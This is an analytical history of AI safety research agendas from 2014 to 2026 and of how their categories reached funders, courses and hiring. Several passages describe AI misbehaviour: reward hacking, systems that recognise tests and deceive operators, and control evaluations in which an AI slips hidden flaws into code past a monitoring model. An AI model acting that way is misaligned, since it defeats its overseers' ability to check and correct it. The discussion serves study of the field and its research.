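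One reason is probably that the four areas lacked a common question. The Sloan committee had at least proposed one, about the mind's capacities, whereas "improving human performance" describes a use for research. A new battery, a drug and a teaching program could all serve that purpose, but their makers would have little to teach one another. Each area also had its own grants, journals and careers, so a biotechnologist had little to gain from becoming an NBIC researcher. The talk of enhancing people also attracted critics, though it is hard to say how much support NBIC lost as a result.

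### Power to stop and power to start

| | Lighthill's survey | Converging technologies |
|---|---|---|
| Who commissioned it | A research council deciding how to handle grant applications | Government agencies, with an advocate of nanotechnology as an editor |
| Who controlled the money | The same council, for most British university science | Many agencies, most of them outside the editors' control |
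| Whether researchers already identified with the field | Yes | Hardly at all |
| What followed | Some lean years, then a revival under another name | Conferences and scattered programmes, but no general discipline |

Control of the money explains the maps' different results better than the commissions do, since a funder commissioned each map. A dominant funder can damage a small field by turning down applications, without anyone else's agreement. To create a discipline, a funder has to persuade universities to offer posts, students to enrol and researchers to describe themselves differently. NSF officials could not arrange all of that with a report, particularly when other agencies paid for much of the research in their figure.

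British AI researchers began to organise long before Lighthill's survey. Alonso's history of the resulting society recounts that in October 1964, after a symposium on AI and the simulation of behaviour, Max Clowes asked the British Computer Society to form a study group with its own meetings and newsletter. When the survey appeared, people were ready to answer it, keep AI's name on a department and regroup when the political climate changed. No comparable group had formed around the four converging technologies, so when the expected programme did not arrive, few people had a reason to keep asking for it. This fits Frickel and Gross's view that a movement needs committed members as well as resources.

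Neither report is a typical failure. Historians remember Lighthill's because AI recovered and became important, and Roco and Bainbridge's because its ambitions provoked much comment. Most failed maps probably had neither advantage. A more representative sample would start with all the proposals that a foundation or research council received in a given year, including those it rejected, and track what happened to each.

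## What the early maps of AI safety drew, 2014 to 2021

AI safety has no diagram as famous as cognitive science's hexagon. Between 2014 and 2021, researchers at universities, companies and non-profit institutes published at least six maps of the field or large parts of it. They were a fairly small group, and three of the six people who wrote the 2016 map also worked on a later one. These maps mostly divide AI safety by problem, whereas the hexagon divided cognitive science by discipline.

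### Theory for machines smarter than people

The earliest of the six came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit organisation in Berkeley, California. *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) is about future systems more intelligent than any person. Its intended readers were mainly technical, including AI scientists, according to *MIRI posts its technical research agenda*, an announcement on an online forum.

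Soares and Fallenstein called such a system "aligned" if it reliably pursued beneficial goals. They divided the work into three challenges: building an agent (a system that chooses actions to reach goals) that reliably pursues the goals people give it, specifying goals that are beneficial, and making sure the agent cooperates while its programmers correct their mistakes.

Four of their six research topics belong to the challenge of reliability. They concern how an agent should model a world that contains the agent itself, how it should choose between actions, how it should reason about logical facts it has not had time to work out, and how it can trust successors more intelligent than itself. The other two are how to make an agent tolerant of its programmers' errors and how it can learn what people value.

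The problem of choosing between actions shows how abstract the agenda was. Suppose a program plays the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate, against an exact copy of itself. Under standard causal reasoning, the program treats the copy's move as fixed and betrays it. But the two programs must make the same move, so both would do better by cooperating. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a theory of decisions that accounts for such logical connections.

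Soares and Fallenstein defended starting with theory by comparing their subject to chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play the game, but in 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the whole tree of possible moves. No computer can search the whole tree, but the ideal defines what programmers' shortcuts should approximate. Soares and Fallenstein thought general intelligence needed a similar foundation before anyone could justify trusting it.

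*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, the revised edition of an earlier agenda, covers topics that researchers could make progress on immediately, that few people were studying, that would help with alignment in particular, and that people could not safely leave to machines. It omits program verification, the mathematical proof that software meets its specification, because a large community was already working on it, though the agenda treats it as crucial. The emphasis on reliability likewise reflects the number of questions ready for study, not a judgement that reliability matters most. The earlier edition gave these criteria in its closing discussion. The revised edition moved them to the introduction, where readers could more easily see that the map was a selection.

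MIRI itself soon supplemented this map with a second agenda, announced in *New paper* (2016). The agenda covered eight research areas concerning machine learning, and MIRI planned to spend about half its time on it.

### A list with room for economists and lawyers

In *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), Russell, Dewey and Tegmark drew a much wider map. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, had co-written the standard AI textbook. Daniel Dewey worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Max Tegmark was a physicist at MIT and president of the non-profit Future of Life Institute. They drafted the document with help from attendees of a 2015 conference on the future of AI, and it became the basis for an open letter that more than 8,000 people signed. They published it in *AI Magazine*, telling AI researchers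 that they had a duty as a profession to make the technology's effects beneficial.

The authors first divided research by when people would need it. The short-term half covers economics, law and ethics, and computer science. They divided the computer science by the ways a system can fail:

- verification, or proving that a system meets its formal requirements
- validity, or making sure that a system which meets them does not still behave badly
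- security, or preventing unauthorised people from manipulating it
- control, or keeping the ability to correct it once it is running.

The long-term half has only these four computer science headings. The paper does not explain why it leaves out economics and law there, though some of the short-term questions about jobs and weapons would presumably become more pressing as systems improved. The section on long-term validity covers several of MIRI's topics, including decision theory and reasoning about logical facts, and cites MIRI's papers.

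Russell and colleagues explicitly excluded almost nothing. They repeatedly described their lists as examples, and being inclusive made sense in an open letter for thousands of people to sign.

### The cleaning robot

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) was for people who build machine learning systems. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané worked at Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups, John Schulman at OpenAI, Jacob Steinhardt at Stanford and Paul Christiano at Berkeley. They wanted problems that researchers could start studying with experiments right away.

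"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" limited its subject to accidents, which it defined as "unintended and harmful behavior" that can result from bad design of AI systems. An accident in this sense happens when a designer has an objective in mind, perhaps only informally, and the system produces harmful results the designer did not expect.

Amodei and colleagues classified accidents by where in the design process something went wrong. Many machine learning systems learn by adjusting their behaviour to score well on an objective function, a formula that rates how well they are doing. In the first kind of accident, a system that maximised this formula perfectly would still not do what the designer wanted. In the second, the formula is right, but applying it often enough during training is impractical. In the third, the formula is right and can be applied often enough, but the system learns badly,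 for example because its training data are too limited. They illustrated these problems with a fictional robot that cleans offices.

| What goes wrong | Problem | What the robot might do |
|---|---|---|
| The objective is wrong | Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that lets it clean faster |
| The objective is wrong | Reward hacking | Cover a mess with something it cannot see through |
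| The objective is too expensive to check often | Scalable oversight | Throw away a stray phone as if it were a sweet wrapper |
| The learning process fails | Safe exploration | Try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet |
| The learning process fails | Distributional shift | Use methods from the office on a factory floor, where they are dangerous |

The broken vase and the hidden mess both come from a wrong objective, but in different ways. The objective that leads to the broken vase leaves out something people care about. A designer could add a penalty for breaking vases but could never list everything in an office that a robot might damage. Amodei and colleagues therefore considered penalising change in general. A simple penalty would measure how much the office has changed from its original state, but the robot would then also resist changes that other people make. A better penalty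 would compare the robot's effects with what would happen if it did nothing. Even this comparison is not always clear, because a robot that suddenly does nothing while carrying a heavy box may cause an accident.

In reward hacking, a system satisfies its reward formula but defeats the formula's purpose. If a cleaning robot's score depends on how few messes it sees, it can score well by switching off its camera. If the designer notices that clean offices use more bleach and rewards the robot for using it, the robot may pour bleach down the drain. Amodei and colleagues argued that these failures have general causes and are not simply mistakes by individual designers. A robot can judge its results only through imperfect sensors, for example, so its designers often have to reward it for an imperfect measure of success.

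Scalable oversight concerns objectives that designers can evaluate only occasionally. The best measure of the robot's work might be how happy the user would be after inspecting the office for several hours, but nobody can do that for every training attempt. One proposal in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" was to give the robot its true score on a small fraction of attempts and let it learn which easily observed signs, such as visible dirt, predict that score. As a first experiment, the paper suggested showing the score on a random 10% of attempts at a simple task such as balancing a pole. It also noted that relying on such signs makes side effects and reward hacking worse, so a single accident can belong to more than one row of the table.

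Safe exploration was probably already the most studied of the five problems. A system that learns by trial and error can make irreversible mistakes. A little prior knowledge can help it avoid some of them, just as someone who wants to learn about tigers knows that buying a book is safer than buying a tiger. Engineers can program a robot helicopter to climb whenever it gets too close to the ground, but they can't list in advance every dangerous action that a system running a power grid could take.

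Distributional shift has the clearest mathematical form. Let *p*₀(*x*) be the probability of meeting situation *x* in training and *p*\*(*x*) the probability of meeting it in use. The system should usually perform well under *p*\* and detect when it is performing badly. One method gives each training example a weight of *p*\*(*x*)/*p*₀(*x*). If pets appear in 1% of training scenes but 10% of real offices, each example with a pet gets a weight of ten. The method fails if the training scenes contain no pets, and the robot might then try to wash one with soap. The method also assumes that the right response to each situation stays the same, and Amodei and colleagues warned that designers cannot test this assumption.

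*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* listed privacy, fairness, security, abuse, transparency and policy as related problems outside its subject. It supported work on all of these, but its definition of accidents excluded most of them. It also kept its distance from the idea of superintelligent machines, arguing that extreme scenarios can lead to unnecessarily speculative discussion. It placed MIRI in a "futurist community" that had studied some of the same problems "at a more philosophical level". This is boundary-work much like Tyndall's, since the paper presented safety as practical and empirical to an audience that might otherwise have dismissed it. The boundary also reflected a real difference, because the paper's problems lent themselves to experiments in a way that MIRI's did not.

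### Three later ways to divide the work

DeepMind, Google's AI company in London, opened its safety research blog with *Building safe artificial intelligence* (2018), by Pedro Ortega, Vishal Maini and colleagues. They hoped to help develop the field and encourage readers to engage with its technical ideas, and they divided technical safety into specification, robustness and assurance. *Safe Machine Learning*, a workshop description for the machine learning conference ICLR, defines specification as stating a system's purpose, robustness as designing the system to withstand disturbances, and assurance as monitoring, understanding and controlling what it does.

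*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), by a DeepMind team that included Ortega, introduced the division between specification and robustness. The team built small simulated worlds for testing learning systems. Each world had a reward that the system could see and a hidden score for the behaviour the designers wanted. If the two differed, the team classed the problem as one of specification, and if they were the same, as one of robustness. This corresponds fairly closely to the split in *Concrete Problems* between a wrong objective and faulty learning.

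Assurance does not fit that rule, because it is something people do and not a cause of failure. Engineers may need to inspect and interrupt a system whether its objective is wrong or its learning is poor. Adding assurance made the scheme less tidy, but it included researchers who try to understand what complicated systems are doing. Amodei and colleagues had called this work "transparency" and left it outside their own scheme. Ortega and Maini thought their three areas covered "a sufficiently wide spectrum" to be useful, as quoted in *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog*, and expected their views to change. They covered only technical work. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, later used the same three categories and spelled out some of what they omit, such as training the systems' operators.

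In *AI alignment landscape* (2019), Christiano drew AI alignment as a tree. He had moved to OpenAI's safety team (Bergal, 2019, *Paul Christiano on the safety of future AI systems*). He presented the tree at a conference of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good. He wanted to show where his own work fitted, and he highlighted the boxes where he spent most of his time.

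The tree divides the goal of "making AI go well" into alignment, competence and coping with AI's impacts. Christiano explained in *Current work in AI alignment* (2020) that an aligned system is trying to do what people want. Competence is how well it succeeds. A household assistant that orders the wrong medicine because it misread a label lacks competence, whereas one that orders whatever earns its maker a commission is misaligned.

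Christiano then divided alignment into ways of handling the "alignment tax", the extra cost of building an aligned AI system rather than an unaligned one. According to an entry on the EA Forum, people can try to get developers to accept the tax, by persuading them individually or helping them coordinate, or can reduce it by improving the methods for building aligned systems. Christiano specified the type of AI only further down, where he concentrated on systems that learn.

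The top level of his tree leaves out little, but he developed some branches much further than others. Rohin Shah, who summarised the post for an alignment newsletter, pointed out that the tree includes a tax for alignment but none for competence or coping with impacts. Shah agreed that competence was less urgent, because a well-motivated system would hopefully check with people before doing anything irreversible.

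*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) was written for machine learning researchers, the same audience Amodei and colleagues had addressed in 2016. Dan Hendrycks was at Berkeley, as was Steinhardt by then, while Nicholas Carlini worked at Google and Schulman at OpenAI. They presented their map as a revision of the 2016 one with five years of hindsight, and named the 2015 priorities as an early work that had helped identify the problems. The 2015 and 2016 maps therefore meet part of the definition of a founding map, since later mapmakers in the field cited them as starting points.

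Hendrycks and colleagues took their principle of division from risk management. They treated risk as the product of how common a hazard is, how much people or systems encounter it, and how much harm it does when they do. A wet floor is a hazard. A fan dries it sooner, a sign keeps people off it, and a young adult who slips is less likely to suffer serious injury than an elderly person. These correspond to three of the map's four areas:

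- systemic safety, which reduces hazards in the surroundings, such as cyberattacks
- monitoring, which reduces exposure by detecting problems
- robustness, which makes systems less vulnerable to unusual events and attacks.

Alignment, the remaining area, makes the AI systems themselves less hazardous, and the wet floor has no counterpart to it.

The map contains 12 problems, and Hendrycks and colleagues graded each for importance, neglect and the likelihood of progress. They judged that resistance to deliberate attacks was already among the most studied topics at leading conferences, while few people were using machine learning to improve cybersecurity, where early efforts would probably pay off. A researcher could use these grades to choose a project, but they warned that neglected problems would quickly become crowded if the whole community did so.

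They left policy, privacy, fairness and ethics aside "for purposes of scope", but said they strongly supported research on them. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) still describes the map as wider than *Concrete Problems* because it includes monitoring and systemic effects.

### A robot that passes its tests and a criminal whose program works

Two cases help compare the six maps. In one, a cleaning robot behaves well in every test and then does damage in a customer's office. In the other, a criminal trains a capable program to break into websites, and it does exactly what the criminal wants. Amodei and colleagues used the hacking program as an example of abuse.

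| Map | Robot that passes its tests | Criminal's hacking program |
|---|---|---|
| Soares and Fallenstein | Reliable agent designs | No topic; a brief warning about operators' power |
| Russell and colleagues | Validity | Partly security; for weapons, law and ethics |
| Amodei and colleagues | Usually distributional shift, sometimes reward hacking | Outside the map, as abuse |
| DeepMind | Robustness or specification, with assurance to detect it | No heading of its own |
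| Christiano | Competence or alignment | Coping with impacts |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Robustness, monitoring or alignment | Monitoring and systemic safety |

Every map covers the robot's failure, but most classify it by its cause. Russell and colleagues use the broadest heading, validity. A proof about a system has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". The robot could fail because φ is false in the customer's office or because ψ never described what people wanted, and validity covers both. Amodei and colleagues separate them. If the office differs from the test site, the problem is distributional shift. If the tests used the same flawed measure as the training, the robot may already have been hiding messes before it reached the office.

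A customer cannot tell from the damage alone which heading applies, and an engineer would have to investigate further to find out. The same is true of Christiano's tree, which puts the robot under competence if it tried to clean properly and failed, and under alignment if it was pursuing something else.

A robot that behaves well because it recognises the test is a harder version of the case. Soares and Fallenstein expected highly intelligent systems to have reasons to deceive their operators, and concluded that even extensive testing would not be enough. Amodei and colleagues touched on this problem when they suggested "trip wires", deliberate weaknesses that reveal a system's attempts to cheat, but conceded that a capable system might recognise them. Hendrycks and colleagues discussed hidden behaviour under its own heading within monitoring. They cited simulated organisms that evolved to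 "play dead" while researchers monitored them, and cars that Volkswagen had designed to get past emissions tests.

Some of the maps leave out the criminal's program because they define failure as a gap between what someone intended and what the system did. The program has the objective its designer wanted and learned it well, so it causes no accident in the 2016 sense. Under DeepMind's scheme, monitoring might detect the misuse, but the specification is correct from the criminal's point of view. Christiano's tree includes the case only under "coping with impacts", which covers harm from systems that are competent and aligned with their users.

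Soares and Fallenstein's definition gives a different result, since a program that breaks into websites does not pursue beneficial goals and so is not aligned. But none of their six topics deals with the operator's motives. They warned that total control over a superintelligent system would give a few people unprecedented power, and then largely set the philosophical questions aside.

In 2015, Russell and colleagues asked whether autonomous weapons would become the tool of choice for oppressors or terrorists, and expected criminals and states to use AI in cyberattacks. They treated misuse partly as a question for lawyers and political scientists. In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues treated it as a problem that engineers can help with, and proposed detectors for new kinds of misuse and machine learning tools that find and repair insecure code.

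### Who could find a place on the maps

The hexagon has a corner marked "linguistics", so linguists can see that the field needs them. The problem maps have no such labels for economists or psychologists, though nothing on the maps excludes them either. Anyone with a useful idea about side effects can in principle contribute, whatever their department, but in practice the way mapmakers worded a problem largely determined who could work on it.

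Only Russell and colleagues named disciplines at length. They called the research "by necessity interdisciplinary" and listed economics, law and philosophy alongside computer security, formal methods and AI. They also expected questions of law and ethics to need political scientists. MIRI's agenda required no particular degree, but hardly anyone without training in mathematical logic or a related subject could have worked on most of its problems. The agenda also left out the modelling of human thought, as Andrew Critch and David Krueger pointed out in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), so psychologists had little obvious reason to join.

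The experiments in *Concrete Problems* use video games, simulated robots and speech recognition, which were already standard tools in machine learning, so a doctoral student in that field could start easily. When they drew on other disciplines, Amodei and colleagues tended to bring in methods rather than researchers. For example, they suggested that statistical methods for working with incomplete models might help with distributional shift, and observed that econometricians had done most of the development. The suggestion would lead a machine learning researcher to read econometrics, but it would give an econometrician much less reason to move into AI safety. By the National Academies' definitions this is borrowing, which can be very productive without making a field interdisciplinary.

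The 2021 map treats philosophy similarly. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that people will need philosophical analysis to correct mistaken ideas about what AI systems should aim for, and that this requires interdisciplinary research. They then proposed that researchers build a system that could score highly in a philosophy olympiad. Although the subject is philosophy, a machine learning engineer is best qualified to start that project.

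## How AI safety maps reach grants, courses and jobs

Grants provide the best evidence of whether anyone has used the AI safety maps, because funders must publish their categories before researchers can apply. Four calls for proposals can be compared: the Future of Life Institute's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015), the NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) and the UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas*, which describes the scope of a fund called the Alignment Project. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, is a US philanthropic funder. The AI Security Institute is a British government body that studies the risks of advanced AI.

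| Programme | Money | How it divided the research | Link to an earlier map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, 2015 | About $7 million | Four computer science headings, plus law and ethics, economics, education and policy | Sent applicants to the 2015 research priorities |
| NSF, 2023–24 | $20 million planned | Robustness, monitoring, inspecting what systems have learned | Similar wording, but no citation in the programme description |
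| Open Philanthropy, 2025 | About $40 million planned | 21 research areas in five clusters | Mostly cites recent experiments |
| UK AI Security Institute, from 2025 | £27 million | Separate questions for separate disciplines | Suggests lists by two companies and a research organisation |

### The map attached to the call

The Future of Life Institute adopted a map more openly than any of the others. In its call, it told applicants to look for suitable project topics in the research priorities document by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark. The call also repeated the document's four computer science headings: verification, validity, security and control. The institute's *Grants F.A.Q* (2015) describes the programme as directed "toward the sort of research" in the document.

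This is explicit adoption, but it is weak evidence of influence, because Tegmark and Dewey helped write the map and run the competition, so they did not need the map to persuade them. Tegmark was the Institute's president. Dewey helped administer the call, according to Open Philanthropy, which later employed him to manage its own grants on AI risk.

The map could still have affected applicants. One successful team, whose summary appears in the Future of Life Institute's *2015 Grant Program*, opened its technical abstract by citing what the priorities document called for. The team planned to study an agent with no incentive to resist its programmers' attempts to correct its goals. MIRI's agenda also included this topic, so the team might well have proposed the same work without the 2015 map and cited the map because the funder had asked for it.

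The call was as broad as the map, and any project to make AI more robust or beneficial was eligible, even if its topic wasn't on any list. The Institute expected to spend roughly half the money on computer science, 20% on policy, 15% on law, ethics and economics, and 15% on education, but the final split would depend on the applications. It chose 37 teams, according to its announcement, *$11M AI safety research program launched*. Most of the money came from Elon Musk, and Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000, according to *Future of Life Institute — Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction* (2015), a record kept by Good Ventures, the foundation that works with Open Philanthropy.

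The Institute wanted to pay for work that would otherwise go unfunded. It told applicants that a good candidate for one of its grants would generally be a poor candidate for National Science Foundation funding, and vice versa.

### Robustness without attackers

Eight years later the National Science Foundation opened its own safety programme, and Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant towards it. An online announcement, *$20 million in NSF grants for safety research*, reported that the call for proposals followed a year of negotiation and described Open Philanthropy's support as essential.

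The NSF wanted systems robust to extreme events and wanted researchers to monitor them for anomalous and unsafe behaviour. Robustness and monitoring are two of the four areas on the map Hendrycks and colleagues had published in 2021. The NSF also listed "competently achieving unintended objectives" among the silent failures it hoped to prevent, a worry much more common in AI safety than in older work on reliable software.

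However, the programme description does not cite the 2021 map and differs from it in important ways. Hendrycks and colleagues had included deliberate attacks under robustness, whereas the NSF ruled out research on securing systems against adversaries. The programme also had no counterpart to their area of systemic safety. Applicants had to state their assumptions about the environment and provide evidence that their system would be safe under them. Russell and colleagues had described proofs about AI systems in the same form, but computer scientists who verify software had worked this way long before AI safety had maps. The safety community probably influenced the programme through the negotiations, but the wording does not show that any particular map did.

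Readers also found their own concerns in the NSF's call for proposals, which excluded work that would improve safety mainly by raising standard measures of performance, such as accuracy. The online announcement described this rule as excluding research that would greatly speed up AI's capabilities. A commenter replied that the rule was narrower, because a tool for understanding how a model works could qualify even if it advanced capabilities more than safety. The NSF awarded $10.9 million in the first round.

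### Stars, daggers and eligibility rules

Open Philanthropy drew a new map for its 2025 call for proposals. After consulting its technical advisors, it listed 21 research areas and acknowledged that the list was biased towards subjects its grant evaluators already knew. It marked its eight favourite areas with a star and three others with a dagger, and asked applicants to avoid those three if they had a choice. The three included new approaches to aligning superintelligence and conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI, both of which are close to what MIRI had proposed in 2014.

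Its accompanying guide, Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), turned many of these areas into rules about experiments. A starred area, control evaluations, shows how this worked. Researchers assume that an AI system may be trying to sabotage its developers, and they test whether the safeguards around it would hold. An eligible proposal needed three parts:

- a set of tasks that resemble valuable work but give a malicious system a chance to do harm
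- a blue team that designs a way of using the AI on those tasks without suffering sabotage
- a red team that designs the AI's attack and tries to achieve a harmful side objective before the blue team shuts the system down.

If the AI is writing software, for example, the red team would have it slip in a hidden flaw, and the blue team might have a second, more trusted AI check the code and pass suspicious parts to a person. The guide refers applicants to a paper by Greenblatt and colleagues for the method. It also required researchers working on unlearning, the removal of dangerous knowledge from a model, to show that an attacker with full access to the model could not recover the knowledge, preferably with a test from a paper by Deeb and Roger.

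Open Philanthropy therefore adopted categories explicitly, but it took many of them from recent experiments rather than from the early maps. This makes sense for a funder that wants results within two years. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* named things that could go wrong, each of which a researcher could approach in many ways, whereas the 2025 guide often specified the experiment as well.

Some traces of the early maps remain. One of the 21 areas, "reward hacking of human oversight", uses a term from the 2016 map, and the call cites work by Amodei and colleagues on the same danger. The guide's discussion of jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to break its developers' rules, also resembles Christiano's distinction between alignment and competence. Open Philanthropy wanted cases in which the model competently pursues a forbidden goal, not misunderstandings or mistakes, because it expected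 those to disappear as models improved. The discussion does not cite Christiano's tree, and ideas shared within a small community would explain the match equally well.

Open Philanthropy helped to pay for three of the four programmes in the table, so agreement among them is not agreement among independent funders.

The word "control" has since spread to other government programmes. Griffin (2026) reports on a blog for grant applicants that the NSF and DARPA, the US defence research agency, announced a research forum called AI Forge in June 2026. Its themes are interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model), AI control and adversarial robustness. If this report is accurate, the NSF now supports work on deliberate attacks, which it had excluded three years earlier. The term "AI control" is distinctive enough to suggest that the agencies took it from AI safety researchers.

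### Questions sorted by discipline

The UK AI Security Institute had two aims for its Alignment Project, and researchers could work on either. The first was to find ways to prevent AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they attempt them, and the second was to find ways to design systems that do not attempt them. Open Philanthropy's control evaluations would serve the first.

Unlike most of the early mapmakers, the UK AI Security Institute organised its research areas as questions for particular disciplines, roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical, and advised applicants to go straight to their own specialty. A psychologist reading *Concrete Problems* had to work out where psychology might help, whereas the Institute's cognitive science agenda describes a problem in terms psychologists already know. Developers train AI systems partly on human judgements of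 the systems' work, and the people judging have limited attention, biases and moral blind spots. The problem is how to design this process so that these weaknesses do less damage.

In *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, the UK AI Security Institute asks economists to find incentives that lead strategic AI systems to behave well. In *Computational Complexity Theory*, it asks researchers to find out when a weaker supervisor can reliably check a stronger system.

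This is much closer to the hexagon than to the 2016 map, and it could help in the same way, by showing people in established disciplines that they are welcome in the field. It also has the same limitation, because separate questions for economists and psychologists are multidisciplinary rather than interdisciplinary in the National Academies' sense, unless the people who answer them later combine their methods.

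The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the fund received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The fund shortlisted 101 and chose 60, in fields that included mathematics, economics and cognitive science. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT won a grant to study what rules and incentives should govern AI systems, and how designers might influence a system's behaviour by deciding what it remembers. The announcement does not break down the applications by discipline, so it is unclear whether the labels attracted more economists than a list of problems would have. The size of the grants, which could reach £1 million, may have mattered more.

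The 60 projects came from only eight countries, according to the British government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026). OpenAI contributed £5.6 million. The government expected a second round in the summer, but the UK AI Security Institute later said in a notice on *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026. A map that depends on one fund can lose its main use within a year, even if nobody disputes its categories.

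### A mapmaker's course and a few team names

The evidence on training and hiring consists only of examples. In the clearest example of a map becoming a syllabus, the mapmaker was again involved. Hendrycks went on to lead the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit whose introductory course on machine learning safety closely follows the areas of his 2021 map. The course came after the map, but because Hendrycks was teaching his own classification, it does not show that the map persuaded anyone else.

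Courses like this can follow a map more quickly than university degrees. Much early training in AI safety took place in online courses and fellowships run by non-profit organisations, which do not need five departments to approve a change. They can drop a map just as quickly for the same reason, and because no accrediting body requires them to cover particular subjects, whereas ABET sets such requirements for materials engineering degrees.

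Funders have tried to influence training directly. The Future of Life Institute invited proposals for summer and winter schools for graduate students and postdoctoral researchers in AI, and it did not require applicants to have published on safety. Ten years later, Open Philanthropy offered start-up money for new academic laboratories, including to people still looking for a faculty post. They could apply even if they thought they might go into industry instead, a sign of how much universities had to compete with companies for the same people.

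University departments usually hire for the long term, and for teaching as well as research, so they tend to define a post by discipline and look for someone with a doctorate in it. A company can set up a team for a current problem, staff it with physicists and programmers, and rename or close it when the problem changes. A category from a research agenda can therefore become a job title at a company fairly quickly, although the job may end when the category falls out of use.

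Government institutes can hire in much the same way. The AI Security Institute has recruited more than 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, and says its structure lets it work like a start-up. Both the institute and the AI company Anthropic have alignment teams. Alignment is also a category on several maps, but the shared name doesn't show that a map led to the hiring. People already in these jobs also make maps. In 2025, Anthropic's Alignment Science team published a list of recommended research directions.

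The UK AI Security Institute also sorts its research by type of risk, with headings such as criminal misuse, autonomous systems and human influence. None of the early maps divided the field in quite this way. A government has to explain to the public what it is protecting them from, and "criminal misuse" is easier for most people to understand than "distributional shift".

### The maps of 2025 and 2026

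Several new maps had appeared by 2026. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) is the most official of the research maps. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of AI companies and government institutes, and the authors revised it after a meeting in May 2026. It covers only technical research on general-purpose AI, so it leaves out AI policy and self-driving cars.

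The 2025 edition divided research into three stages: assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems once they are in use. In 2026 Bengio and colleagues added societal resilience, which means preparing society for the failures and misuse that the other three do not prevent. Their reason was that incidents had grown and prevention alone was not enough. For example, once a company publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), anyone can download the model and remove its safeguards.

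The same document sorts the research a second time, for policymakers, under seven headings that include cyber misuse, child safety and the security of openly released models. Filtering dangerous material out of training data, for example, falls under development in the first scheme and under biological security or child safety in the second. An official can use the second scheme to write a call for proposals without understanding the stages of system development.

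Bengio also chaired the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). The countries that attended a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England had requested the series of reports. The 2026 report sorts risks rather than research, and has only three categories: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks (Inside Privacy, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, 2026). Nearly every accident that could happen to the cleaning robot of 2016 would count as a malfunction.

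Researchers have also drawn less official maps. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) sorts about 800 links to research, up from about 200 in 2023. Its compilers used to distinguish mainly between controlling systems and understanding them, but now distinguish between methods that treat a model as a black box and methods that look inside it. A postdoctoral researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI produced another map, *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* (2025), and called it a rough attempt, probably biased towards familiar areas.

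Silva (2026) used such maps to count safety papers in *Whose Safety?*, published in November. The study covered 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics accepted between 2020 and 2025. An AI model read the titles and abstracts, picked out 2,182 papers on safety and sorted them into 19 categories, which Silva had adapted from the 2025 Singapore Consensus and Anthropic's list. The maps thus explicitly influenced how Silva measured the field. The number of safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, or from 0.5% to 6.4% of all the papers.

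### What became of the early categories

These later maps show which of the early categories survived.

| Early category | Date of the map | Position by 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Theory of ideal agents | 2014 | Persisted on a small scale: 37 papers in Silva's count |
| Verification and validity | 2015 | Persisted in the Singapore Consensus, with validity renamed validation |
| Control | 2015 | Split into two meanings |
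| Scalable oversight | 2016 | Persisted with a changed emphasis: 113 papers |
| Reward hacking | 2016 | Persisted as one of Open Philanthropy's 21 areas |
| Negative side effects and safe exploration | 2016 | No heading of their own in Open Philanthropy's list or Silva's |
| Distributional shift | 2016 | Mostly outside Silva's definition of safety, as ordinary reliability |
| Transparency | Outside the 2016 map | As interpretability, the largest category: 761 papers |
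| Systemic safety | 2021 | Partly returned as societal resilience |

The terms "verification" and "validity" appear to be the best evidence that later AI safety maps copied earlier ones. The Future of Life Institute's call explained verification with the question "Did I build the system right?" and validity with "Did I build the right system?", and the glossary of the 2026 Singapore Consensus has almost the same two questions. Russell and Tegmark also sat on the Consensus's steering committee. But the pair of questions was already a common saying among systems engineers, and Bengio and colleagues describe both terms as central to that field, so mapmakers could have borrowed the questions from engineering both times. The meaning of verification has also loosened, from proof in 2015 to a 2026 definition that accepts qualitative reasons for thinking that a system meets its specification.

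"Control" is harder to follow because people now use it in two ways. Russell and colleagues meant the ability to correct a system after it starts running. The Singapore Consensus uses roughly the same meaning but adds monitoring. Open Philanthropy used the word for a narrower test, in which researchers assume the system is working against them. A funder and an applicant could both support "control research" but have different projects in mind.

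The term "scalable oversight" probably comes from the 2016 map by Amodei and colleagues, since the name is unusual and has not changed. In 2016 the typical problem was that it was impractical to check a robot's work after every attempt. The term has since broadened because the systems that researchers study have changed, and the 2025 taxonomy from Berkeley also applies it to work that people cannot judge directly at all. One proposed remedy is debate, in which two AI systems argue and a person decides which is right.

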